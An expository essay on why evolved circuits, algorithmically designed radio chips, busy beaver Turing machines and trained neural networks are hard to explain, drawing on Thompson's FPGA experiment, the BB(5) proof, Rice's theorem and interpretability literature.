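Intel's engineers could say what each part of the Pentium's divider was for, even though one part was wrong. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced a working circuit whose parts nobody had chosen for a purpose. A program varied the connections at random and kept the versions that scored well. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the experiment, the first to evolve a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry can be reconfigured.

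### Telling two tones apart without a clock

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, the same configurable type as Apple's Maggie, with 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours with a simple logic function and send the result onward, or pass a neighbour's signal through unchanged. Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner, where 1,800 bits (18 per cell) set every function and connection. This allows 2<sup>1,800</sup> configurations, a number with 542 digits.

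The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 or 10 kilohertz. The output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one frequency and a steady 0 volts for the other.

Telling the two tones apart is easy with a clock. The wave is high for half of each cycle, so each pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kilohertz and 50 microseconds at 10 kilohertz. A designer with a one-megahertz clock could use a nine-bit counter that starts from zero at each pulse and reaches 500 for the slower tone or 50 for the faster one. Its top bit, which stands for 256, would be 1 at the end of the pulse only for the slower tone. Anyone who knows this can work out that the circuit would change its answer at about 2 kilohertz.

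Thompson provided no clock and no outside components that could serve as a timer. Each cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish pulses at least 10,000 times longer than that. Many people thought this was impossible.

### The selection loop

The program was a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It went through these steps:

1. Generate fifty random strings of 1,800 bits.
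2. Reset the chip and load one string into it.
3. Play ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, and add up the output voltage during each tone.
4. Calculate a score from the totals, then test the next string.
5. When all fifty have scores, copy the best one unchanged into the next generation.
6. Fill the other 49 places with offspring of the current strings. The top-ranked string can expect twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. In 70% of cases, splice two parents together at a random point. Then flip a few random bits, 2.7 per string on average.
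7. Go back to step 2 with the new generation.

The score was proportional to the difference between the two sets of totals:

- | k<sub>1</sub> × (total output for 1 kHz) − k<sub>2</sub> × (total output for 10 kHz) |

Thompson chose the constants in the scoring formula so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. When both constants were 1, small measurement effects gave such wires a score slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier attempts that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1 also failed. Thompson thinks the score has to reward very small improvements. The score was never based on anything inside the circuit.

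| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz but with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes |

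Sometime after generation 1,400 the two outputs swapped, which did not affect the score because the formula ignores the sign. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. By then the program had run about 250,000 trials of five seconds each, over two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project, so the search "consumed no human time".

### Cells that mattered without a connection

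Thompson had all 1,800 bits of the final circuit and began by removing the parts that could not matter. Tracing the wires back from the output eliminated about half of the cells and connections. A program then fixed the output of a randomly chosen cell at 0 or 1, measured the score again, and left the cell fixed if the score had not dropped. Some cells had effects too small to measure individually, but fixing all of them together visibly harmed performance, so Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch rare spikes. After this process, 32 cells remained.

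A few of these cells had no wired path to the output. Holding one in the top left corner constant caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Holding the logic function of another, at the bottom right, constant badly disrupted the circuit, although the result of that function was not sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, neither of which a netlist includes.

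The cells were meant to be logic gates, but Thompson's search had none of the timing rules that keep a chip like the 6502 from using voltages that are still changing. Turing's "convenient fiction" that a switch is always on or off was therefore no longer a safe assumption. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

The circuit's only time reference was the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature. During the search, the chip's case stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C, the output for the 10-kilohertz tone began to flicker. When he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the 1-kilohertz tone flickered instead.

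Thompson also loaded the configuration into a different corner of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. In a later test, the original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

### What Thompson and Layzell could explain

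Thompson later studied the circuit again with a colleague, Paul Layzell. They wanted to understand it because the search had tested each circuit for only five seconds at a time, and some circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change behaviour. They compared their methods more to neuroscience than to electronic engineering, and warned that it may be impossible to say what each part of an evolved circuit is for.

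They first treated every cell as an ideal logic gate, which gave them an ordinary circuit diagram with several feedback loops. In many of the gates, one input could make the others irrelevant, as a 0 does in an AND gate. Whenever the tone was high, such gates cut every loop except the one that holds the output, and the gates in the other loops stopped changing within about 20 nanoseconds.

Experiments then showed that the output changed only immediately after the input fell from high to low, and that a single pulse was enough. The circuit was therefore sensitive to the length of the pulse, like the designer's counter. But a counter changes throughout the pulse, and this circuit was inactive for almost all of it. Somehow its output 200 nanoseconds after the pulse still depended on how long the pulse had been.

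Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time, which sometimes altered the circuit or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working and saw no activity. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, and it detected none. A simulation that allowed for different delays and stray capacitances never distinguished the tones, and neither did a copy of the circuit made from separate chips.

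The best clue came from the circuit's ancestry. In the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency, the output oscillated after each pulse. It oscillated faster or slower depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The circuit's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and mutations had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

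The final circuit contained the same kind of oscillation. After a pulse, one part began to oscillate in one of two ways, and the rest turned the difference during the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well enough to simulate it. It also explained the effect of the unconnected cells, which all lay beside or on the wires between the two stages. The delays on those wires were critical, and changing them in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

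They could not explain how the length of the pulse determined which oscillation began. They ruled out several possibilities, including heat from the circuit, and guessed that some unknown capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. So they could explain how the circuit used its timing signal, but not where the signal came from.

Thompson and Layzell did not know the timing mechanism, but they could still conclude from their partial account that the circuit was very unlikely to drift slowly into some other behaviour, because the logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high. Nobody could use the account to calculate how the circuit would perform on another chip.

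The 6502's opcode 8B also depends on physical details that the netlist leaves out, but ordinary programs avoid it. In Thompson's circuit, the main function depended on a physical effect that the configuration bits didn't describe. Thompson and Layzell also had no complete record of a run, because probing the circuit could change it, and no manual explaining what each part was for.

### Newer chips and other evolved circuits

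Xilinx, the maker of Thompson's chip, soon discontinued it, and manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit does. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, revived the method on a cheap modern chip whose configuration format outsiders had reverse-engineered. They evolved an oscillator and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a very different frequency, around 30 kilohertz. Heating the original chip to 62°C greatly raised the frequency until the output stopped.

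A hand-designed oscillator also varied between chips, from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz on four of them. Whitley and colleagues had built it as a chain of cells that pass a signal from one to the next, so it is clear from the design that slightly slower cells would lower the frequency slightly. They had no comparable explanation of the evolved oscillator from which they could have predicted that it would fail.

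*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's task on the same type of modern chip. It reports an evolved circuit that distinguishes the tones and a setup that can load configurations more than 130 times as fast as earlier setups.

A search that scores only the output can also succeed in ways its makers didn't intend. Whitley's team scored their oscillators by counting how often the output rose past 2 volts in a second. The best one held its output high with irregular dips, which produced roughly the right count without a regular rhythm. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) covers an experiment in which Jon Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and got a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from its surroundings. Knowing that the circuit is a radio explains much of its output. Some circuits from the same experiment that did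 oscillate were harder to explain. Bird and Layzell wrote that it had "proved difficult to clarify exactly how" they worked.

### Radio chips with irregular metal patterns

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses automated search to design chips that send and receive radio signals. At very high frequencies, both the shape of a piece of metal on a chip and what it connects to matter. Designers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust their dimensions. In December 2024, Karahan, Liu and colleagues published *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, which presents a method that starts from the desired behaviour and doesn't need a template.

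A program divides an area into small squares and decides which ones to fill with metal. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2<sup>400</sup> patterns, a number with 121 digits. The target is a set of scattering parameters, which describe how much of a signal entering at one terminal comes out at another, for each frequency. Calculating these from the physics is slow, so researchers train a neural network to estimate them from the pattern, which lets a genetic algorithm try many patterns quickly. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, this method took about six minutes to design a chip 0.3 millimetres across, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

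The group has built and measured some of its designs. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes an earlier 30-to-100-gigahertz amplifier with a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" metal network. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes a 2026 article in which Sengupta compares one layout to a QR code, and reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Gruet (2026) reports in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that a PhD student at the University of Southern California has extended algorithmic design of radio chips from one metal layer to several.

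In a press release carried by Wireless Design Online (2025), Sengupta says of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The claim about understanding is true in a narrower sense than it is for Thompson's circuit. The equations that govern metal and electromagnetic waves are well known, and an engineer can remove one square, run a full simulation and see what changes. The search also used a model of the metal, so its designs could not depend on a quirk of one particular chip. Engineers can say what the metal network does in the amplifier, but they can't yet explain how its shape does this in terms of smaller parts with their own functions, as they can for an adder. Live Science's *Humans cannot really understand them* points out that the program treats the chip as a single object rather than assembling it from existing elements.

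AI systems also help design processors, including the ones that run AI. Google's AlphaChip learned by trial and error where to place memory blocks and logic gates on the company's AI processors. The Kempner Institute's *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"* describes VeoPlace, which uses a model trained on images and text to arrange components. Both programs decide where the parts go but don't change the logic. An engineer may not know why the program put a block in one corner, but can still explain how the chip computes a sum by referring to the adder and the registers, because those do the same job wherever they are.

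### Constraints that make search results easier to explain

Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, argues that evolved systems can't be classed as computing mechanisms, because in general people don't understand how and why they compute. This seems too strong, because it would mean that Thompson's circuit became more of a computing mechanism when Layzell helped to explain it, although the circuit had not changed.

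A better reason to expect search to produce obscure results is that a program that tests complete circuits doesn't need the restrictions human designers rely on. To design Thompson's circuit on paper, a person would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Because this is impractical, designers restrict how parts interact and build up in levels, as the 6502's team did. Thompson presents these restrictions as a concession to human limits, but they also allow someone else to explain the machine later. For evolved circuits, Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, recommend judging a circuit "according to what it does, not how it does it".

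But people can impose the same restrictions on a search. Gwaltney, in *A VHDL Core for Intrinsic Evolution of Discrete Time Filters*, confined evolution to a clocked structure that can implement digital filters. A simple filter of this type calculates each output from the current input and the previous output:

- y<sub>t</sub> = b × x<sub>t</sub> + a × y<sub>t−1</sub>

If a search settled on b = 0.1 and a = 0.9, an engineer would recognise a filter that smooths out rapid changes, and could calculate its response to a tone of any frequency. The engineer could do this even though a program had picked the numbers, because people had chosen a form whose behaviour they already understood.

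Banning feedback loops also helps, because the output then depends only on the present inputs. Gordon and Bentley say that evolved circuits with this restriction are often easier to understand than neural networks. They also describe pattern-recognition circuits that Tetsuya Higuchi and colleagues evolved using a search that favoured short descriptions. This preference was meant to make the circuits work on new patterns, but a shorter description also leaves less to explain. These restrictions don't guarantee an explanation, because a large circuit without loops could still be a tangle of gates with no recognisable parts.

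Thompson proposed a different way to keep circuits from depending on one chip. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward only circuits that worked on all of them. Such a circuit could not rely on a peculiarity of a single chip, but it could still use an undocumented effect that all the chips shared, so it might be reliable and remain unexplained. Researchers at Sussex later evolved robot controllers on an array of reconfigurable transistors, including circuits that had to work in several areas of the array. They also developed a method of analysis that gave them some insight into how the circuits worked.

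Design restrictions have disadvantages. Thompson thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the tone task, though he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Thompson and Layzell also argued that conventional structures may be hard to improve through small random changes, so a search confined to them could miss good circuits or fail altogether. Dropping the familiar templates helped Sengupta's group improve on existing radio chip designs.

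## Tiny programs with fully known rules and unknown behaviour

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain partly because its configuration bits left out physical details such as stray capacitance. A machine that exists only on paper has no such details, so its rules describe it completely. It does the same thing every time, and the smallest examples fit on one line. Even so, mathematicians needed decades to work out what some of these machines do.

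### A machine with four rules

Turing described the standard kind of paper machine in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a small number of states, here labelled with letters. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule table gives the symbol to write, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and the next state. With two states and two symbols, the table has four entries.

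| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move left or right: right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move right, halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape that contains only 0s. If the head starts on cell 3, the complete record looks like this.

| Step | State | Cell | Reads | Writes | Then | Cells 1 to 4 afterwards |
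|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 0 | 1 | right, B | 0010 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 0 | 1 | left, A | 0011 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 1 | 1 | left, B | 0011 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 0 | 1 | left, A | 0111 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | right, B | 1111 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | right, halt | 1111 |

An explanation could hardly be shorter than this record, but we can still use the table to answer what-if questions. If B's entry for 0 moved the head right instead of left, the head would move right at every step, onto cells that still contain 0. The machine can halt only by reading a 1 in state B, so we know without running it that this version would run for ever.

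The mathematician Tibor Radó turned such machines into a contest in 1962. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. Of the 6,561 possible two-state tables, none that halts runs longer than the one above, so S(2) = 6. The next values are S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. Radó thought in 1963 that the four-state case was "entirely hopeless at present", and a proof took another twenty years.

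### Ten rules and 47 million steps

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the best five-state candidate in 1989 with a search that ran for about ten days. In the usual shorthand, 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to B".

| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | halt | 0LA |

This machine halts after 47,176,870 steps. Its run has a simple structure that is hard to see in the table. From time to time, the machine is in state A with its head on a 0, directly to the left of a solid block of 1s, and the rest of the tape is blank. What happens next depends only on the length of the block:

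- a block of 3k becomes a block of 5k + 6
- a block of 3k + 1 becomes a block of 5k + 9
- with a block of 3k + 2, the machine halts

The blank tape counts as a block of length 0. The lengths that follow are 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366 and 12,284. The last is 3 × 4,094 + 2, so the machine halts. The number of steps in each pass also follows from k. In the first case it is 5k² + 19k + 15. The fifteen passes take 47,176,870 steps in total.

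Fifteen lines of arithmetic therefore replace a record of 47 million steps, and they also give the outcome of runs that never happened. For example, the machine would have halted after 18 steps if it had started next to a block of five 1s. But the rules don't make it obvious why the actual run lasts so long. If each remainder after the first were equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the chance of avoiding a 2 thirteen times in a row would be about one in 200. Such an improbable run is not surprising, because Marxen and Buntrock searched millions of machines and kept the longest run.

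### Sorting 181 million machines

To prove that no halting machine runs for more than 47,176,870 steps, someone had to determine whether every other five-state machine ever halts. A machine still running after that many steps might run forever or halt later. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group found this value. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in entries that the machine never uses or in the names of the states. The group's program starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when a machine reaches it, trying each option in turn. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

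| How the proof settles them | Machines |
|---|---|
| The machine halts early or falls into a loop | 175,373,810 |
| A closed set of configurations contains no halting one | 6,011,759 |
| A longer simulation reaches the halt | 183 |
| The machine reduces to one already settled | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

A loop here includes a pattern that repeats while drifting along the tape. A configuration is the tape's contents, the head's position and the state. The second method looks for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that no step can leave, and in which the machine never halts. The argument about the altered two-state machine uses this method, with the set of all configurations in which the head's cell and every cell to its right are 0.

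The proof only had to establish whether each machine halts, which is often much less than explaining what the machine does. A closed set may include many configurations that the machine never reaches, so a person can check that the machine runs for ever without knowing what it writes on the tape.

The thirteen individual proofs required more understanding. All thirteen machines had appeared in the work of Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, whose 2003 program left 43 machines unsolved. Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of its tape, and writes numbers as sums of Fibonacci numbers. For example, it writes 17, which is 13 + 3 + 1, as 100101. It would halt only if the counters got out of sync, and they never do. Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps and then repeats a pattern that takes 8,468,569,863 steps. No computer could get that far one step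 at a time, so researchers found rules that skip long stretches of the run.

An anonymous contributor called mxdys finished the whole proof in spring 2024 in Coq, a program that checks proofs. People who trust Coq need to read only a 121-line file with the definitions and the theorem. The result is therefore on firmer ground than Brady's proof for four states, in which he examined the last machines through long printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that they would never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* also confirms Brady's result. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate most of the five-state proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the proof for the last machine was added on 25 July.

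### Six states in late 2026

The record six-state machine, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps. 10↑↑3 stands for a tower of three tens, 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup>, so this number is a tower of tens whose height is another tower of tens, whose own height is a tower of eight tens. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. Nobody could ever have a complete log of this run. People know that the machine halts only because they found short rules for it, like the ones for the five-state champion.

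Nobody has determined S(6). On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent machines once, down from 1,064 at the end of July. The wiki attributes much of September's progress to AI solvers.

Some of the remaining machines depend on problems like the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. From 7, the numbers go 22, 11, 34, 17 and so on, and reach 1 after sixteen steps.

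The best-known of these six-state machines is Antihydra. Its run amounts to the following procedure:

1. Start with the number 8 and a score of 0.
2. If the number is even, multiply it by 3/2 and add 2 to the score.
3. If the number x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2 and subtract 1 from the score.
4. Halt if the score falls below 0. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and the score after these eight is 10. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even were as random as coin tosses, the chance of this ever happening, given how high the score has already risen, would be about 5 × 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>. Researchers are therefore almost certain that Antihydra runs for ever, but they can't prove it. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that such estimates can be wrong, since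 a bad probabilistic model can assign a 100% chance of halting to a machine proved never to halt. Another six-state machine has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting, so nobody can confidently guess whether it halts.

Brubaker points out in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* that Antihydra does not quite encode the Collatz conjecture. The two problems are similar, but solving one would not automatically settle the other.

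AI systems have started to find descriptions of this kind. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used Google's Gemini models on undecided machines. Their system runs a machine, compresses the tape into repeated blocks, and prompts a model to propose rules for how the blocks change. It tests the proposed rules on further runs and then proves them in Lean. The models work from records of runs and never analyse the rule table directly. The system found exact Collatz-like rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. It is still unknown whether any of them halts.

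So people can have a short, accurate description of a machine and still not know something as basic as whether it ever stops. That is the case with Antihydra, even though anyone could use its procedure to predict the next few thousand numbers or work out what would follow from a different starting number.

### Why no method works for every program

Turing proved in 1936 that no general method decides whether programs halt. A modern version of the proof starts from the assumption that there is a program H that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program would halt on that input. One could then easily write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops for ever if H's answer is yes, and halts if it is no.

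When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "loops". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This also means no program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop.

A general test for halting could settle some open conjectures, because a program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that goes through the even numbers greater than 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. In September 2026, Joseph Shunia described a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

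For some machines, it may be impossible to prove whether they halt. theHigherGeometer (2026) reports one with 230 states that halts only if ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, lead to a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof from those axioms can show this, because a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that they cannot prove their own consistency. Its builders can still say exactly what the machine is doing at every stage and what would make it stop.

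Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in the early 1950s. Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly determine for every program whether the program has that property. For example, no method can determine for every program whether it gives 14 for 2 + 3 × 4. To see why, take any program Q and write a calculator program that runs Q, ignores its result, and then works out the sum, multiplying first. This program gives 14 exactly when Q halts, so a general test for "gives 14" would also be a general test for halting.

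The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains a multiplication. It also doesn't cover questions about a limited run, such as whether the program stops within a thousand steps, because anyone can answer them by running the program.

### Are there shortcuts?

Turing and Rice left open how much work it takes to predict the output of a program that does finish. In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram proposed that for some systems there is no quicker way to find the outcome than to run them step by step. He called this computational irreducibility.

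His best-known candidate is Rule 30, which Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* explains with rows of black and white squares. The colour of each new square depends on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. The new square is black if the left neighbour is black and the other two are white, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. When the first row has a single black square, the colours down the middle column look like a series of coin tosses.

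A similar rule, Rule 90, makes a square black when the squares above-left and above-right differ. This rule does have a shortcut. Comparing the binary digits of two numbers, each at most twenty bits long, gives the colour of any square in the millionth row without working out the rows in between.

The main difficulty with Wolfram's idea is proving that a shortcut doesn't exist. He has offered a prize for determining whether computing the nth square in the middle column of Rule 30 always takes at least about n units of work. Complicated-looking output is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut. The five-state champion's tape also looks irregular, but it has a fifteen-line shortcut, and there was also a shortcut through Skelet #1's 10<sup>51</sup> steps of apparent chaos.

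A shortcut is also hard to define. A Turing machine with more symbols and a larger table can usually do several steps of a smaller machine at once, so almost any computation can be made faster by a constant factor. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye have tried to define irreducibility formally in a way that allows for this. Other critics say computer scientists were already using more precise tools to study the minimum work a problem requires.

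Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld raised a different objection in 2004. They grouped the squares of systems like Rule 30 into larger blocks and showed that some systems that seem irreducible in full detail follow simple, predictable rules at the block level. Irreducibility, where it exists, therefore limits exact prediction but leaves room for higher-level explanations.

### Particular chips and networks

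The theorems of Turing and Rice are about methods that have to work for all programs, so they don't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. The five-state proof settled all 181,385,789 of its machines because any machine one method couldn't decide could be passed to the next, and people could study the last thirteen themselves.

Both theorems also assume unlimited memory, but real machines have a fixed amount. A 6502 with 65,536 bytes of memory has 2<sup>524,288</sup> possible memory contents, a number with about 158,000 digits. Without outside input, the machine must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle someone could always find out which by waiting long enough. In practice, the wait would be far too long, and neither theorem addresses running time.

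Engineers avoid most of this difficulty by writing programs whose behaviour they can work out in advance. A loop that counts down from ten and stops at zero has to end, because the count falls by one each time. The Collatz procedure is just as short, but its numbers go up and down, and nobody has found a quantity that shrinks at every step. As with the countdown, Intel's engineers could prove their dividers correct because each step of a division keeps the remainder within a known limit.

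A trained neural network usually does a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each input, so it always finishes. It also has a finite number of possible inputs. A network that classifies black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible inputs, a number with 237 digits. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking what such a network does, though nobody could try every picture. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. This means that no method is efficient for all such networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. But a particular network may be much easier to check than the worst case.

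A language model that keeps producing text and reading it back is closer to a Turing machine, especially if it can store notes outside the network. With unlimited storage, some questions about what it would eventually do could be undecidable in general. Explaining one answer it has already given is a different task, because that run was finite. Whether a short explanation exists depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts without anyone planning an argument like the one for the countdown loop.

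## Small trained neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. In many networks, it then replaces a negative total with 0, an operation called ReLU.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small networks from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, describes one with two neurons and ten weights, each of them 1 or −1. It takes in two numbers, one after the other, and finds the smaller. If we call the neurons P and Q and start both at 0, they change as follows when a number x arrives:

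- new P = ReLU(x − P + Q)
- new Q = ReLU(−x + P − Q)

After the network processes the second number, it gives the first number a score of P − Q and the second a score of Q − P, and its answer is the number with the higher score. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, P and Q are 3 and 0 after the first step and 2 and 0 after the second. The first number scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the answer is 3. P − Q always ends up equal to the second number minus the first, which explains every answer the network gives.

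People chose those ten weights, but normally a program finds them by training. The designers fix the architecture, meaning the number of neurons and how they connect, and the program fills in random weights. The designers also choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent:

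- new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

If a weight is 0.4, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.38. The program may repeat such steps millions of times. ARC's researchers wrote their tidy version only after studying a trained network of the same shape. The trained network's weights were less regular, and it got about one answer in 13,000 wrong.

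### A hundred lines of code and millions of weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do and can adapt them to new tasks. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect them all and compute every internal value, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that people understand how to make a network far better than they understand the trained network itself.

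The argument depends on the idea that understanding needs a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows of such a short list of rules for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, without much success, because any small set of rules leaves out many others that would further improve a player's results. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity.

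Lillicrap and Kording think the same is true of most of what people and networks learn about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no shorter principle would let someone work out these facts. Physicists can replace Weinberg's "mountain of computer tape" with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure because all the atoms in a gas are alike. Brain cells may each be different and carry traces of a lifetime's experience, so Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a similar summary of a brain could do what the brain does.

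If an explanation has to be short, some outputs may not have one. Suppose a network has memorised a telephone number. We can say that the number was in the training data, but that is a fact about how the network was made. The shortest account of what inside the network produces the digits may be little more than a list of them. Other outputs of the same network may be easier to explain, since a network that is incompressible as a whole could still add numbers by a simple rule.

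A partial explanation can also be useful. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough model of eye movements could help with practical predictions, but object that compressed models of complex tasks tend to perform badly. Poor performance matters less if the explanation only has to answer questions about the network rather than replace it. For example, a commentator can explain that a move in Go rescues a group of stones without being able to play at the same level.

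Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, agrees that labels such as "face detector" leave out much of what image-recognition networks do, but expects that shorter descriptions exist. Some networks work as well with a fraction of their weights, and one study found that as many as 95% of a network's weights could be predicted from the other 5%. These results show that the weights are redundant, but redundancy alone does not make them understandable. Lillicrap and Kording cite image-recognition networks that researchers had compressed to about 100,000 numbers, which still meant nothing to people reading them.

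Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the same distinction with a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They think explanations are compressions that help people understand. They also state the assumption behind attempts to reverse-engineer networks, that a network that handles new cases well does so by methods people can understand. They call this a conjecture, and allow that networks may also memorise answers or rely on many unreliable rules of thumb.

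### Why training is hard to foresee

The other half of Lillicrap and Kording's argument, that people understand how networks are made, is also open to question. Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity (not knowing why a trained network gives its outputs) from learning opacity (not understanding how its weights develop during training). Researchers have the training code, the data and every setting, so learning opacity can't come from a lack of access. Stein and Raidl attribute it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

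The result of training a neural network can be sensitive to the starting point. A formula that biologists use for animal populations illustrates this sensitivity. In it, the next value of x is 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, the tenth value is about 0.53, but starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. In training, changing the range from which a program draws its random starting weights can decide whether the network learns at all. For one type of network, such a change altered the error rate on new examples by up to 12%.

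Training also involves feedback. The slope for each weight depends on all the other weights, and changing that weight alters the slopes for the others. Researchers therefore rarely have a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network will develop, and have to run experiments and generalise from the results. Training is also sensitive to the data and its order. In one experiment, changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

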